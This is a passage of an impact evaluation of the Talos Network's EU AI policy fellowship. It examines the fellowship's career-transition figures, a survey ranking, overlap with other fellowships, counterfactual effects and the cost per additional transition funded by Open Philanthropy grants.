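A few unusually successful fellows could matter more than the overall percentage who move into AI policy. By 2030 Talos wants to have more than 400 graduates, with more than 200 moved into AI policy careers and more than ten in "highly significant roles", according to Conrad. That target is about half of graduates, well below the 70% that Talos now reports, so Talos either set a cautious target or used a stricter definition. If much of the benefit comes from the few in highly significant roles, then a percentage that counts a working-group chair the same as a junior researcher is a poor measure of how much good the programme did.

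### The 2024 cohorts

Open Philanthropy's two grants probably paid for the 2024 cohorts, but Talos has not published separate results for those fellows. Its late 2024 claim about careers covered only earlier alumni, and the later figure of 58 out of 83 includes both the 2024 fellows and other alumni.

If about 36 of the 83 were 2024 fellows, the other 47 came from other years. Even if all 47 found relevant jobs, at least 11 of the 58 who found such jobs must have been 2024 fellows. The true number is therefore roughly between 11 and 36, and would be about 25 at the average rate. These limits assume that all the 2024 fellows are among the 83.

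The summer cohort finished in January 2025, ten months before Talos published the figure. Training for Good estimated that a career transition takes 18 months or more, so some of those fellows may have found jobs later.

### The 80,000 Hours survey

In its 2025 appeal, Talos wrote that a survey had "independently validated" its success by ranking it the "#2 source of AI policy talent globally". The survey, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, received responses from 38 leaders of organisations working on the safe development of advanced AI.

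80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, a newsletter summarising the answers, does put Talos second, but on a list of good ways to build skills, made up of programmes that respondents mentioned more than once. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, came first, and MATS, a larger research programme, came third. 80,000 Hours did not publish the number of mentions, so readers can't tell whether many respondents named Talos or only a few. The list also covered AI safety in general, with no separate ranking for policy. Talos may have seen more detailed results, but its description goes beyond what the newsletter supports.

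The result is still good for Talos, a small European programme, because several people who hire for this field recommended it and it came ahead of better-known programmes. They were judging its usefulness as training, though, rather than comparing its graduates with other candidates.

### Fellows who did more than one fellowship

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in nine AI safety and governance fellowships. Of the 62 Talos fellows, 20 (32.3%) had done at least one other fellowship, compared with 21.5% across all nine. Eleven had done one before Talos and twelve afterwards, so three had done both. Seven people had moved directly between Talos and the fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and four between Talos and MATS.

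If someone completes a research fellowship, then Talos, and then joins the AI Office, both programmes can truthfully list that person as a success, and a funder who adds up their results will count one career twice. People who came to Talos from another fellowship were probably already trying to enter the field, so Talos is less likely to be the reason they entered it. Talos may have been a useful step for those who did another fellowship afterwards, but they evidently still wanted more training, funding or contacts.

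The other 42 had no second fellowship on their profiles, which makes it easier to credit Talos for what they did next. The real overlap may be higher, since Clay thinks people are less likely to list junior or less competitive programmes, and some of the 62 were current participants who had not yet had time to do another fellowship. With only 62 profiles, the margin of error on the Talos figure is about 12 percentage points either way, so the difference from the average may be much smaller than it looks.

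Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni across the nine programmes still worked in AI safety. If so, 70% is not unusual for a fellowship of this kind. But Clay made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement. The dataset also covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it, so the 80% is probably too high.

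### The promised evaluation

In November 2022, Training for Good announced an external review for the second half of 2023, partly to guard against its own motivated reasoning, and said it would share the review publicly by default. Charity Entrepreneurship's profile gave the date as October 2023 and the purpose as estimating the fellowship's counterfactual effect on careers. The evaluation was under way by December 2023, and Training for Good expected to publish the results in early 2024. No published evaluation has been found.

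Training for Good also wanted to estimate the good a fellow was likely to do over a lifetime, subtract what the same person would have done without the programme, and adjust for how much of the difference was due to Training for Good. It treated the number of career transitions as only a proxy for this. The 70% that Talos now reports is a version of that proxy, and there are no public estimates of the other quantities.

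Talos Network's *Request for Proposals*, apparently from autumn 2025, describes a consultancy of about three months to evaluate Talos's impact so far and set up ways to track it. Talos wanted the data to improve its programmes and support fundraising. There is no public report from this work either.

### What would have happened otherwise

A fellow's job is an effect of the programme only if the fellow would not have found similar work without it. Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* argued that the programme could change a career most by helping at its "first inflection point", around the end of a degree, when a lack of contacts, confidence or money can keep good candidates out. Talos later wrote that many placements become permanent jobs for people who "otherwise may not have entered the field".

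This is plausible for some fellows, especially those who needed the stipend. But the programme had room for only about one in fifty applicants in spring 2025, and it selects for strong academic records and an existing interest in AI. People chosen this way would have a fairly high success rate even if the training taught them nothing. The fellowship may also have helped some people enter the field sooner. If a fellow would have found the same job a year later, the programme's effect is roughly one extra year of work rather than a whole career.

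How much credit the grants deserve also depends on whom employers would otherwise have hired. A commenter on Talos's 2025 appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than those people would have, and pointed out that Talos had not included this among its uncertainties. If the AI Office has one vacancy and hires a Talos fellow, the runner-up would probably have done the work otherwise. The fellow's contribution is the difference between what the two would achieve in the job, which could be small or even negative. The runner-up may also do something useful elsewhere.

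Talos could answer that its fellows understand and care about severe risks from advanced AI, while the runner-up might not. Employers told 80,000 Hours that European citizens who know about AI safety are hard to find, which gives this some support. Where good candidates are scarce, a fellow may be much better than the next person on the list, or may fill a post that would have stayed empty. The argument is weaker for a popular junior job at a think tank. It also depends on concern about catastrophic risk making someone better at the job, which critics of this kind of funding dispute. Alumni who start organisations don't take a job from a runner-up, but they compete for staff and donations.

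### Comparing fellows with finalists

Harvard's People Lab has shown how to test whether a fellowship changes careers. Its study, *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, covers more than 2,000 applicants to four US programmes that bring people into public service, and compares fellows with finalists who did not take part. The researchers used professional profiles to follow careers for up to 19 years, and compared how each group's employment changed from before the programme to after it. This removes the effect of differences between the groups that stay the same over time.

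In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank later, but fellows were still significantly more likely to work in government at least eight years after starting. Finalists more often went into universities, consulting, law or other private work. So a fellowship can have a large and lasting effect on where people work, even when all the applicants were keen on public service.

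The effect may be a different size for Talos, because these are American programmes for government work and Talos fellows mostly go to think tanks. But Talos could use the same method by taking everyone who reached the final interview since 2022 and looking up their jobs two years later. If 70% of fellows and 40% of unsuccessful finalists worked in AI policy, the fellowship's effect would be about 30 percentage points, but it would be only about ten if 60% of those finalists did.

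Fellows may already have been stronger candidates than finalists, so the fairest comparison would be between people just above and just below the cut-off. A single cohort of 20 is too small for this, so Talos would have to combine several years. Some finalists will also have done other fellowships, so the comparison would show a smaller effect than if Talos were the only programme available. It also wouldn't show whether a fellow does better work than the person an employer would otherwise have hired, which is what the commenter asked.

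### What a career transition costs

The cost per fellow depends heavily on which costs one includes.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| The two grants, $461,069, divided by about 30 fellows | About $15,400 per fellow |
| Talos's stated cost of one more placement | $18,000 in 2024, €20,000 in 2025 |
| Talos's 2026 budget, €2.5 million, divided by about 50 fellows | €50,000 per fellow |
| The same budget divided by 35 career transitions (70% of 50) | About €71,000 per transition |
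| The same, if half the transitions would have happened anyway | About €143,000 per additional transition |

The result of $15,400 is low because the grants covered only part of the cost. Talos had a budget of more than $1.5 million for 2024, or at least $42,000 for each of about 36 fellows. (Open Philanthropy was paying for some of the rest too, since Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* describes a separate grant of $662,378.)

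The stated cost of one more placement is the right figure for a small donor, as long as someone else is already paying for the staff and teaching. Most of that cost is probably the stipend. At the rate given in *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, the call for the summer 2024 cohort, the stipend for a six-month placement came to €12,000.

For a funder that keeps the whole organisation running, the relevant cost per fellow is closer to €50,000. That is somewhat too high for an ordinary fellow, because the 2026 budget also pays for new work such as the programme for senior professionals. Dividing by successful fellows alone raises the figure to €71,000, since it then includes the money spent on the 30% who did not succeed.

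The last row halves the number of transitions, which doubles the cost of each. Nobody knows whether half is the right share. If the fellowship had the same effect as the American programmes, 30 percentage points, it would produce 15 additional transitions among 50 fellows, at about €167,000 each. That could still be good value if a few of those people influence how the EU enforces its AI law, but not if most of them do work that others would have done equally well.

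The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many career transitions the two grants paid for. If 2024 cost $1.5 million and led to 25 transitions, each one cost about $60,000, so the grants' $461,069 paid for seven or eight. If half of those would have happened anyway, the grants can be credited with about four.

This divides the credit in proportion to the money, but Open Philanthropy's effect also depends on what other donors would have done. If another donor would have replaced the money, the grants mainly freed that donor's funds for something else. If nobody would have, Training for Good might have had to cancel a cohort, and the grants could deserve more than their proportional share of the credit. In late 2023 Training for Good named no other large donor that was ready to pay, and Talos's failed appeal on Manifund a year later suggests that small donors would not have replaced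 the money either.
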